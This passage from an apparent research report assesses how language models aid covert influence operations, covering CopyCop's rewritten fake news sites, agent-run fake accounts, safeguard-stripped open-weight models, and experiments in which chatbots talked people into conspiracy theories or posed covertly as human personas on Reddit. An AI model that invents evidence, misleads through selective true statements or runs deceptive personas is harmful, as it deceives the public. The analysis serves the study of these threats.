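| Attention is scarce | Largely, although an agent can join discussions that already have an audience | Platform data on how many real people a campaign reaches for its money, with and without agents |
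| People seek out what suits them | Less well, since a fake person can approach readers in a group they already trust | Counts of how often ordinary users meet accounts later proved fake, whether or not the posts are true |
| Mass persuasion is hard | Unknown, because the main field experiments tested campaign contact and advertising | Trials with people who are free to ignore the messages, comparing conversation with advertising |
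| Better quality adds little | Probably for polish, but a relevant answer to an objection is a different kind of improvement | Experiments that vary polish and responsiveness separately while keeping the claim and source the same |

### Old methods at higher speed

People who investigate influence operations have reached a similar view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) drew on more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. Its investigators repeatedly saw operators add AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of its models providing novel capabilities, but that statement concerned hacking cases, not propaganda.

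OpenAI's later reports mostly fit the same pattern. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) described operators who combined AI with familiar tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used different models for different tasks.

The October 2026 report included a Russian operation that OpenAI called "Dark Clark". Its operators apparently controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. According to Johnson, OpenAI considered it the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted, and gave it a higher impact rating than the Iranian campaign. But the centre's local employees, who seem not to have known that they were working for Russians, produced most of its original content. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*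 (2026) notes that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) adds that they also used it to translate and edit.

Synthetic media may still have contributed to the operation's impact. The operators spread a fake audio clip in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company appeared to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. But forged recordings and front organisations are old techniques.

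The strongest evidence against the investigators' view came from the *New York Times* in September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to run campaigns with very little human involvement. US officials said the agents handled every stage, from opening fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok to coordinating the messages. The operators had built the agents on Chinese open-weight models, mostly with the safeguards switched off.

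If the officials are right, some operators have started to build new workflows around AI, which OpenAI had not seen among its own users. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI cannot see agents that run on somebody else's copy of a Chinese model. The officials spoke anonymously and described the campaigns as crude, and their account does not establish that the agents maintained lasting personas or adapted to the people they interacted with. Logs from one of these systems would help settle the matter by showing which decisions the agents made themselves and whether any real users replied.

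## Does a compliant model let a small team produce more?

A compliant model helps propagandists publish more. In the best-measured case, a fake American news site more than doubled its daily output after adopting one. Outsiders rarely learn how many people an operation employs, so the amount of work this saves is harder to estimate.

The site belonged to CopyCop, which researchers also track as Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about Zelenskyy's luxuries.

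### A chain of invented newspapers

CopyCop's websites have names such as the Miami Chronicle and the Boston Times, and most of what they publish is real news that a language model has rewritten. The security company Recorded Future described the method in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). The operators took articles from outlets including Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix, and had a model translate them or give them a political slant. They sometimes forgot to remove their instructions to the model, and more than 90 articles on one site still contained a request to criticise the Macron government's policies from a conservative point of view.

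The rewritten news mainly helps make invented stories believable, because a site with hundreds of ordinary stories looks like a working newspaper. In April 2024, for example, the network's London Crier claimed that Zelenskyy had bought Highgrove House, an English country house associated with King Charles, for £20 million. Recorded Future concluded that people wrote these targeted stories, while software very likely produced and published part of the rest automatically. Each site published a new article about once an hour.

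In the three days after Recorded Future exposed the network on 9 May 2024, the operators registered nearly all of the 120 new web addresses that the company later linked to them. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) counted more than 1,000 invented journalists on the new sites. Rewritten versions of other outlets' articles appeared there within 24 hours of the originals. By early June, however, hardly anyone had shared the AI-written articles on social media.

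The CopyCop network set up about 300 more sites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Ninety-four of them targeted Germany around its February election, and at least 141 posed as French news outlets.

The number of sites is a poor guide to how much the network achieved, or even how much it wrote. Some of the French sites were mirrors of others. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. Once a model can supply the text and a standard template can supply the layout, another website costs very little, so an operator has no strong reason to check whether anyone read the last one.

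### How many writers would it have taken?

Recorded Future counted over 19,000 articles on CopyCop's sites as of March 2024, excluding DCWeekly, an older site in the network. Some later accounts present this running total as a monthly rate. For example, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* gives over 19,000 articles per month.

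We can estimate the real rate from the dates on which the operators registered the sites. The earliest date that Recorded Future lists is 19 January 2024. If the count ran until the end of March, it covered 73 days:

19,000 / 73 ≈ 260 articles a day

If it stopped on 1 March, it covered only 43 days, and the rate was about 440 a day. One site has no registration date in the list, and if that site started earlier than the others, both estimates are too high.

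Suppose that a writer can rewrite one article an hour, works eight hours a day, and takes two days off a week. The sites publish every day, so the number of writers needed is:

writers = (articles per day × 7) / (8 × 5)

Writing an article from scratch takes longer, so the table also shows how many people the network would need if each wrote three a day.

| Assumed output | Writers at 8 rewrites a day | Writers at 3 original articles a day |
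|---|---|---|
| 260 a day (count ended on 31 March) | 46 | 121 |
| 440 a day (count ended on 1 March) | 77 | 205 |
| 633 a day (the mistaken figure of 19,000 a month) | 111 | 296 |

Even the lowest of these figures would staff a fair-sized newsroom, and some of those people would have to read French or Russian. Nobody has published how many people worked on CopyCop, so these figures measure how much the model wrote but not how many jobs it replaced.

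They also probably exaggerate how much the model helped the operators, who were unlikely to hire 46 people to write filler. Before DCWeekly had a language model, it simply copied other outlets' articles. If someone needs two minutes to copy an article and change the name of the source, 260 articles take less than nine hours, about one person's working day. The model therefore saved the work of dozens of writers only if the operators needed new or slanted text, and it saved almost no work if they only needed to fill pages.

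The same problem affects cost estimates. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared the price of ten articles a day from different sources. They priced a human-written article at $15, based on what one Chinese content service charged for 500 to 800 words, which comes to $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini could produce the same number of articles for about 30 cents, and Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, could do it for about $9 on a rented machine.

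At these prices, 260 articles a day would cost $117,000 a month with human writers, $234 with Llama and about $8 with Gemini. The gap is so large that the exact prices hardly matter. But the prices cover only the text, and they are estimates rather than records of actual spending.

CopyCop's output is also hard to compare with the Internet Research Agency's, because the agency's staff did much more than write. A rewritten Fox News article that nobody shares is not equivalent to a post from an account that somebody has spent a year building up. Williams and colleagues cite a figure of almost 1,000 pieces of content a week from the agency's 400 staff at its height, or about two and a half per person. CopyCop published 260 articles a day, or around 1,800 a week.

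### One website before and after

DCWeekly is a much better comparison because it used a language model for only part of its existence. It claimed to be an American news site, with invented journalists and a professional-looking design. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied it in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025).

Until September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On 20 September, the copying stopped. The new articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere that day, but the wording was original. One carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers had collected a nearly complete record of the site before it was exposed that December, so they could compare articles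 from before and after the change. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

After adopting the model, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline. Including the slow months would have made the increase look larger.

Copying was already quick, so the model probably increased output by giving the site more suitable articles to publish. When the site could only copy, it depended on a few outlets that already wrote with the slant it wanted. With a model, it could take a story from Fox News and add hostility to Ukraine or to Democrats, or translate a story from Russian state media. The model also seems to have helped choose the stories. Notes left in some articles show that it scored them for importance, giving 75 to a report about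 alleged abuses at the US tax agency.

This is the strongest evidence that a model increased a real operation's output, but it comes from one site, and the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as new money or staff. They also had no access to the site's accounts, so they could measure the extra articles but not any savings.

### More subjects and more languages

Wack and colleagues also tested whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. They used a statistical model to estimate how the text of each article was divided among 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy of that division:

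H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the text spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 before the change to 0.45 after it, and it rose regardless of how many topics they used.

The score describes individual articles, so it shows that a typical article mixed more topics. It is weaker evidence of a wider range overall, because a newspaper could double the number of subjects it covers without changing the score if each article kept to one subject.

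The study's other test measured the articles' topics directly. A language classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted a description, such as "The text mentions guns." Between June and October 2023, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. International news also rose, while US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The increases remained after the researchers allowed for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. Without that check, the war between Israel and Hamas, which broke out in October, might have explained the higher score for guns.

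DCWeekly changed what it covered, but we can't tell whether its operators intended this. They had switched sources, and the new mix of topics may just reflect what Fox News and Russian state media were reporting.

In 2024, the wider CopyCop network published mainly in English and French. In 2025, it added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili through a set of sites posing as a fact-checking organisation called Truefact. A small operation would once have needed a translator for each of these languages, so translation may be one of the most useful things a model offers.

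Recorded Future counted the languages but did not test whether Swahili speakers found the articles natural. The operators do not seem to have taken much care, since the Turkish and Ukrainian sites both kept the website template's placeholder name, The World Times.

### About as good as before

More output would help an operator less if readers trusted it less. Wack and colleagues tested for a drop in trust in a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly picked ten DCWeekly articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and asked participants how credible they found the website that published them.

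The two sets of articles scored almost the same, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The older articles were copied from people who wrote for partisan and state outlets, so the model roughly matched human propagandists. The result applies only to articles about Ukraine, because the researchers kept to one subject to make the comparison fair.

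Website articles need to look professional, and comments from supposed voters need to sound like ordinary people. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 participants in Britain to judge whether articles, account profiles, posts and replies came from a person or a machine. Participants attributed 62 per cent of Llama 3's items and 59 per cent of Gemini's to a human, both higher than the average for items that people had written.

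The 13 models they tested did less well with local detail. On average, participants thought humans had written 53 per cent of the items attacking members of Parliament from a left-wing perspective, but only 44 per cent of the false claims about local voting arrangements. Most of the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the newer ones generally did better, so today's models would probably score higher.

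Variety also helps text pass as human, which matters most to an operator who wants to run many false personas. In the experiments with right-wing or voting content, participants were more likely to think a person had written an item when it differed from the model's other answers to the same request. Ten comments can each sound natural but still look fake as a group because they resemble one another.

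### What CopyCop gained from private models

DCWeekly and the early CopyCop sites appear to have used OpenAI's hosted models. By 2025, the network had very likely moved to models on its own servers. Recorded Future thinks it was probably using one of two versions of Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3 8B that other people had modified to remove the safeguards.

This is an inference from several clues. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow whom Recorded Future considers the network's likely operator, has spoken about using an uncensored Llama model, and a French television interview showed software on his screen for running models privately. One article also included model output that gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The version of Llama that seemed to fit best has a cutoff of March 2023, so the match is only approximate, but models often give the wrong date for their own cutoff.

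Nobody has measured whether the move increased CopyCop's output. Its operators had already produced more than 19,000 articles, apparently with hosted models that would rewrite news with a political slant. They may have wanted a model that was easier to push towards Russia's point of view. Dougan complained in January 2025 that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train one on. OpenAI also could not cut off their access to a private model.

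The change may even have made the work worse. Some articles contained the model's own comments, including a warning that it could not visit websites, and the model had trouble returning text in the structured format the operators requested. Recorded Future points out that removing a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions.

The stray comments do not prove this, since the hosted models' output also contained plenty of them. The formatting problems are better evidence, although a model as small as Llama 3 8B might have had them even with its safeguards intact. Larger open-weight models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Removing the safeguards seems to have done more to make CopyCop independent of American companies than to increase the number of articles it produced.

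### Agents that run the accounts

CopyCop used models mainly to write. On 18 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that AI agents also ran the accounts in campaigns linked to Iran, China and Israeli groups. If that is accurate, the agents save much more labor than automated writing alone, because troll farm staff spend much of their time running accounts.

The best-documented example is IntelEye, an Israeli company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts before Israel's elections. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post summarised the findings in *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026).

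IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the *Times* that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. The posts on both sides of the political argument are consistent with that explanation, but also with an attempt to make the argument angrier.

According to Sellek, only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the company bought worked, and the agents that commented on posts to increase engagement were not very successful. Sellek had a reason to play down the results, since the company was defending itself against an accusation of political manipulation. Still, poor results would fit the US officials' view of the campaigns as crude.

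These reports contain no measurement of output like the one for DCWeekly. They give the number of accounts, but not how much the accounts posted, how many people supervised them, or how many accounts the same people could have run by hand. A thousand accounts would be a remarkable saving in labor if three employees controlled them, but not if fifty people were correcting the agents' mistakes.

In an August 2026 report quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Meta called the use of AI in automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content a "technically significant development".

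But not every operator has gone that far. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes an Iran-based network that Meta removed the same month. It had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, some posing as ordinary Americans. Its operators used AI for some content, including memes, but a few people could run 35 accounts by hand. There is no public evidence that this network was part of the campaigns in the *Times* investigation.

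### What still needed people and money

CopyCop depended on outside support even after a model took over most of the writing. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, reportedly helped pay for the servers that ran CopyCop's private models. People still produced the campaign's most important stories, some of which needed forged documents, fake whistleblowers or videos edited to look like television news. Recorded Future thinks the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, an organisation in Moscow, did much of this work. The network also continued to need its influencers.

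The agent-run campaigns had their own costs. IntelEye's experience suggests that an operator may have to pay for ten accounts to get one that works. If an account cost $1, each working one would cost $10, and a cheaper model would not reduce that.

An operator who wanted clean text would also need at least two proofreaders, since reading 260 articles a day at three minutes each would take 13 hours. CopyCop seems to have economized on proofreading. In June 2025, its Silver City News published what it called an exclusive about a massive Russian attack planned on Ukraine. The article ended with a note from the model about trying to provide a clear and concise summary of the original text.

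## Can a compliant model change people's minds?

A compliant model can change the minds of people who have agreed to talk to it, and it doesn't need a jailbreak. The most direct evidence comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), who found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that models could talk Americans into conspiracy theories about as effectively as out of them. The first version, from January 2026, reported three experiments, and a later version added a fourth, for a total of 3,996 participants.

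### Arguing for and against the same theories

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that 9/11 was an "inside job", and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A language model condensed the theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 continued.

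The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. The chatbot received the participant's description as the opening message, so it could address that person's reasons from the start. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, then rated the theory again. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that the AI might give inaccurate information.

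Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a jailbroken GPT-4o, which the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to refuse as little as possible. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. In Study 2, 814 people talked to the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time. Average belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The researchers could not detect a difference in size between the rise and the fall in either study.

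Everyone in these experiments talked to a persuasive chatbot, so we can't tell how much people's ratings would have changed without one. But people were randomly assigned to the two groups, so comparing them is fair. In Study 1, the groups moved 13.6 + 12.1 = 25.7 points apart. On average, two people who both started at 50 would have finished at about 64 and 38, depending only on their chatbot's instructions.

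Debunking did, however, produce more of the very large changes of mind. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between the size of the change and political identification, religiosity or age.

### How little the jailbreak added

The jailbroken model raised belief by only 1.7 points more than the standard one. This difference is uncertain because the two studies used separate groups of participants. The jailbroken model also wrote less, about 820 words per conversation compared with 1,250, which may have reduced its effect.

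The jailbreak made so little difference because the standard model mostly complied. In both studies, the instructions explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, and OpenAI's safeguards at the time rarely prevented it from doing so. Someone without a jailbroken GPT-4o could therefore use the ordinary version for this task, so removing the safeguards provided almost no uplift.

A jailbroken copy on a private machine would still give an operator more secrecy, but the experiments measured only persuasion.

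### Misleading people with true statements

Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 818 people, but required the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whereas Study 2 had allowed it to invent evidence. The chatbot still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.55 points, and debunking worked as well as it had in Study 2.

Part of the drop from 11.9 points came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all. This happened 14.8 per cent of the time, often because the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. We can use these figures to estimate the effect when the model did argue for the theory:

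(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

In their discussion, Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply. By this rough calculation, however, weaker arguments mattered at least as much, because they account for the fall from 11.9 to 7.8 and non-compliance accounts for the rest. The researchers' own estimate is that, where the model complied, the truthful version kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect.

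Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. Someone who wanted to cast doubt on the Moon landings could accurately point out that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the Apollo 11 broadcast and that the flag seems to ripple in the footage. They would just have to leave out that broadcasters kept copies and that a rod held the flag out.

The models often used true statements to mislead people, even when they were free to lie. An automated fact-checking system gave a low accuracy score to 26.5 per cent of the claims that the jailbroken model made in favour of conspiracy theories, compared with 11.8 per cent of those it made against them. A fact-checker would therefore not have flagged most of the claims it made for a false conclusion. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1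 and 11.5 in Study 2.

A safeguard against false statements would therefore weaken a persuasive chatbot but not stop it. Study 3 is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers did not register a separate plan for it in advance and treat all its results as exploratory.

### Four newer models

Study 4 assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models of the time, all with their usual safeguards. As in the first two studies, the instructions allowed the models to make up evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to promote a conspiracy theory.

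| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Three of the four models needed no jailbreak, and their effects were larger than GPT-4o's. They also wrote more (the four models averaged around 2,580 words per conversation), but the participants were different too, so length may not be the reason. Of these three, the model that made the most false claims was the least persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but other experiments have also found that false claims add little persuasive power.

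GPT-5.2 mostly would not mislead people. In 62.5 per cent of conversations, it argued against the conspiracy theory despite its instructions, and in another 15.6 per cent it openly refused. People whom it was supposed to convince came away more sceptical than they had been. (The researchers judged whether the models had complied by adapting an existing benchmark for attempts to persuade.)

This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of request. A jailbreak might also matter most here, since GPT-5.2 without safeguards could perhaps have raised belief as much as the other three did. The study did not test such a version. However, an operator would have little reason to jailbreak GPT-5.2 while comparable models comply when asked.

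### Corrections and sharing

The researchers detected no lasting harm from the misleading conversations, because they corrected the false claims straight away. After talking to a pro-conspiracy chatbot, people read a notice that it might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

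That is good evidence that people can still be corrected after a few minutes of persuasion. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately, addressed exactly what each person had heard, and reached everyone. A covert operator's targets would be unlikely to get a correction that met any of these conditions.

People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After conversations with a chatbot promoting it, the share rose by 8.8 points for Claude, 8.5 for Grok and 4 for Gemini, none of them statistically significant. Yet the same three models had moved private belief about equally in both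 directions.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people may worry about damaging their reputation by sharing something false. That worry could limit campaigns that rely on ordinary people to spread a story, but it is less of a safeguard against an operator who already has a thousand accounts and wants readers to believe what those accounts post.

The paper reports conflicting results on which chatbot people preferred. According to its abstract, people who talked to the pro-conspiracy chatbot found it more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who talked to the debunking one. Costello and colleagues reported much the same in January, based on the first three experiments. But in a pooled analysis of all four, limited to conversations in which the model complied, the debunking chatbot received better ratings, by 0.23 standard deviations, and slightly higher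 trust. The fourth experiment or the exclusion of non-compliant conversations might explain the reversal. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results, so it would be unwise to conclude that people prefer a chatbot that misleads them.

### Why the conversations work

The best explanation so far for why models persuade people is that they can produce many relevant claims very quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested this on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlike the conspiracy experiments, this study had a control group that held no persuasive conversation, so the reported effects exclude any drift in people's ratings.

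Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. This weakens the sceptics' case where it relies on evidence about articles and posts, because replying to each reader seems to add a persuasive effect that better writing does not.

Each model also received one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which usually draws on personal experiences and non-judgemental listening.

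Giving the models a participant's existing views, or details such as age and party, added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Simon and Altay had already cited similar results for GPT-4. Fears about propaganda tailored to each voter therefore look overstated, at least for the kinds of tailoring tested so far.

Professional fact-checkers and a language model counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a chatbot that made 25 claims would move someone about 4.5 points further than one that made ten. But the researchers varied the instructions and training, not the number of claims directly, so some of the effect could come from other things that changed at the same time, such as how confident the model sounded.

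Costello and colleagues offer a plausible reason why this works for conspiracy theories too. People can't check 15 or 20 claims during a conversation, so a claim only has to look like a fact. A human propagandist could use the same technique but would need to know the subject very well or write very quickly.

### The cost in accuracy

Pushing the models to make more claims made them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an operator who combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. The chatbot would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent would be inaccurate. That is between six and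 seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of this approach, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one large open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. Study 3 only partly fits this account, because banning false claims there did weaken the case for conspiracy theories. The difference may be due to the subject, since there are plenty of true arguments on both sides of a dispute over housing policy but far fewer for the claim that the Moon landing was faked.

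### Training a small model to persuade

For covert operations, Hackenburg and colleagues' results on training matter more than the small effect of the jailbreak. They trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. Across the open-weight models they tested, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. Training a model to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing.

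With this help, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. CopyCop probably used an altered model of the same size and family. Larger models were generally more persuasive, but ten times as much computing power was expected to add only 1.6 points, so an operator without the best model loses less persuasive power than one might expect.

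This result may be hard for a small team to repeat. The second model was trained on 56,283 conversations in which researchers had measured people's opinions before and after, and a covert operator would have trouble collecting comparable data. It was also a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's own service, so even with the small Llama model, the system was not entirely outside a developer's view.

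### The secret experiment on Reddit

The people in all these studies knew they were talking to a machine, while the targets of an influence operation do not. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to fill this gap by using the undisclosed personas mentioned earlier on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing can award its writer a "delta", and the researchers used these to measure success.

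Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI-written reply. Some came from models that saw only the post. Others came from models that also saw guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on past activity. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case, software picked the best of 16 drafts, and a researcher checked it before it appeared.

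According to the forum's moderators in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* later examined 1,532 of the comments with the help of a language model and found that 43 per cent adopted some identity, 65 per cent appealed to personal experience and 75 per cent cited an outside source. Human commenters on the forum usually don't make such claims to authority.

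The draft's main claim is that the AI replies were three to six times as successful as human comments. Replies based only on the post earned deltas 17 per cent of the time, personalised replies 18 per cent, and replies in the forum's style 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments.

The comparison with humans is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to people and machines. The 3 per cent figure covers ordinary users who replied to whatever they liked, many of whom probably wrote a quick sentence or two. The AI accounts replied only to posts that a filter had judged answerable without recent knowledge, and they posted the highest-ranked of 16 drafts. An experienced human debater who could also choose from 16 drafts might have done well too.

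The researchers also discarded more than half of their data. They had replied to 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining posts produced around 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced one, the success rate would be:

70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6 per cent

This is still over twice the human figure, so the deletions alone can't explain the result. The lack of a fair human comparison is a bigger problem.

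A delta is also a low bar for persuasion. A poster gives up nothing by awarding one, and may do so for a single good point while keeping the same overall opinion. Nobody asked the posters later what they believed. Some of them may not have been people, and the researchers had no reliable way to check.

The experiment can compare the three kinds of AI reply with one another, because the researchers did assign those at random. Personalisation made almost no difference, which agrees with the British results, and imitating the forum's style seems to have made the replies less effective. The experiment can't show how much the false identities helped, if at all, because it had no version without them. Some of the persuasion may have come from sympathy for an invented survivor rather than from the strength of the argument.

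The draft also reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. However, Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts. That leaves 13, the number the moderators listed as still active when they revealed the experiment.

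There will probably never be a full paper to resolve these questions. The researchers decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Retraction Watch reported that they had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee and that the study's leader received a formal warning.

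### From paid volunteers to strangers online

Costello's and Hackenburg's teams both recruited through online survey services, so the sceptics' objection about paid participants applies to both. British participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but averaged seven, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting, though they had already set aside time for the survey.

The conspiracy experiments also excluded anyone who firmly believed or rejected their theory, so an average change of 12 points among the undecided is weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect a committed believer. This exclusion matters less for ordinary politics, where people who initially disagreed with the position moved further than average. However, that was a change in agreement with a policy. The field experiments that found almost no effect from campaign contact and advertising measured choice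 of candidate, which may be much harder to change.

It is unclear whether concealing that a chatbot is AI would make it more or less persuasive. The full title of *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* adds that they do so "not because of but despite" people perceiving them as AI, which suggests that a hidden chatbot might do better. But in the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, and an anonymous account would lose that advantage. The experiments on labelled messages found no significant difference in persuasiveness, but they did not involve conversation.

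A covert account also has less room to use the technique that works best. Comments in the Reddit experiment had a median length of 226 words, while GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words in a typical conversation about a conspiracy theory. An account posing as a retired soldier would soon look odd if it answered every remark with a dozen statistics.

The conspiracy experiments measured belief only on the same day, so they can't show whether the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, but most of the effect had faded.

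Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, since people must first receive a message and then accept it. Nearly all the evidence here concerns acceptance. Suppose that a conversation moves someone by 10 points, that 40 per cent of the effect lasts a month, and that one in every hundred strangers an operator approaches is willing to have such a conversation. The average lasting effect on everyone approached is:

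10 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.04 points

The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the average effect is proportional to it. If one person in five would talk, the effect would be 0.8 points, which could matter in a close local referendum. Hackenburg and colleagues call this the critical bottleneck, because they don't know how many people would voluntarily keep up a long political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

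## Do these campaigns reach anyone?

Most covert campaigns reach very few people. Those that reach more tend to do so through a newspaper, politician or popular influencer who already has an audience, and AI-written text usually plays a small part in that. When OpenAI published its first cases, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations there, thought AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, getting material in front of people in a way that seemed credible (Michigan Public, 2024).

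### How the Breakout Scale works

OpenAI's investigators rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) argued that investigators can rarely tell whether a live operation has changed anyone's opinion. They would have to poll its audience before and after, but they usually find an operation when it is already well under way. Counting views is a poor substitute for polling. According to press reports, the Internet Research Agency's posts may have reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook, but that figure covers only one platform and doesn't measure how often each person saw them.

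Nimmo therefore looked at how a message spreads. An operation first plants it in a community, such as a Facebook group for supporters of one candidate. If someone unconnected with the operation then carries it to a new audience, the message has broken out. The six categories measure how far it has broken out.

| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | Twitter accounts accused Polish protesters of being fake, posting 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, and the campaign died within hours |
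| Two | The message reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any | A pro-Chinese network had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted to its posts |
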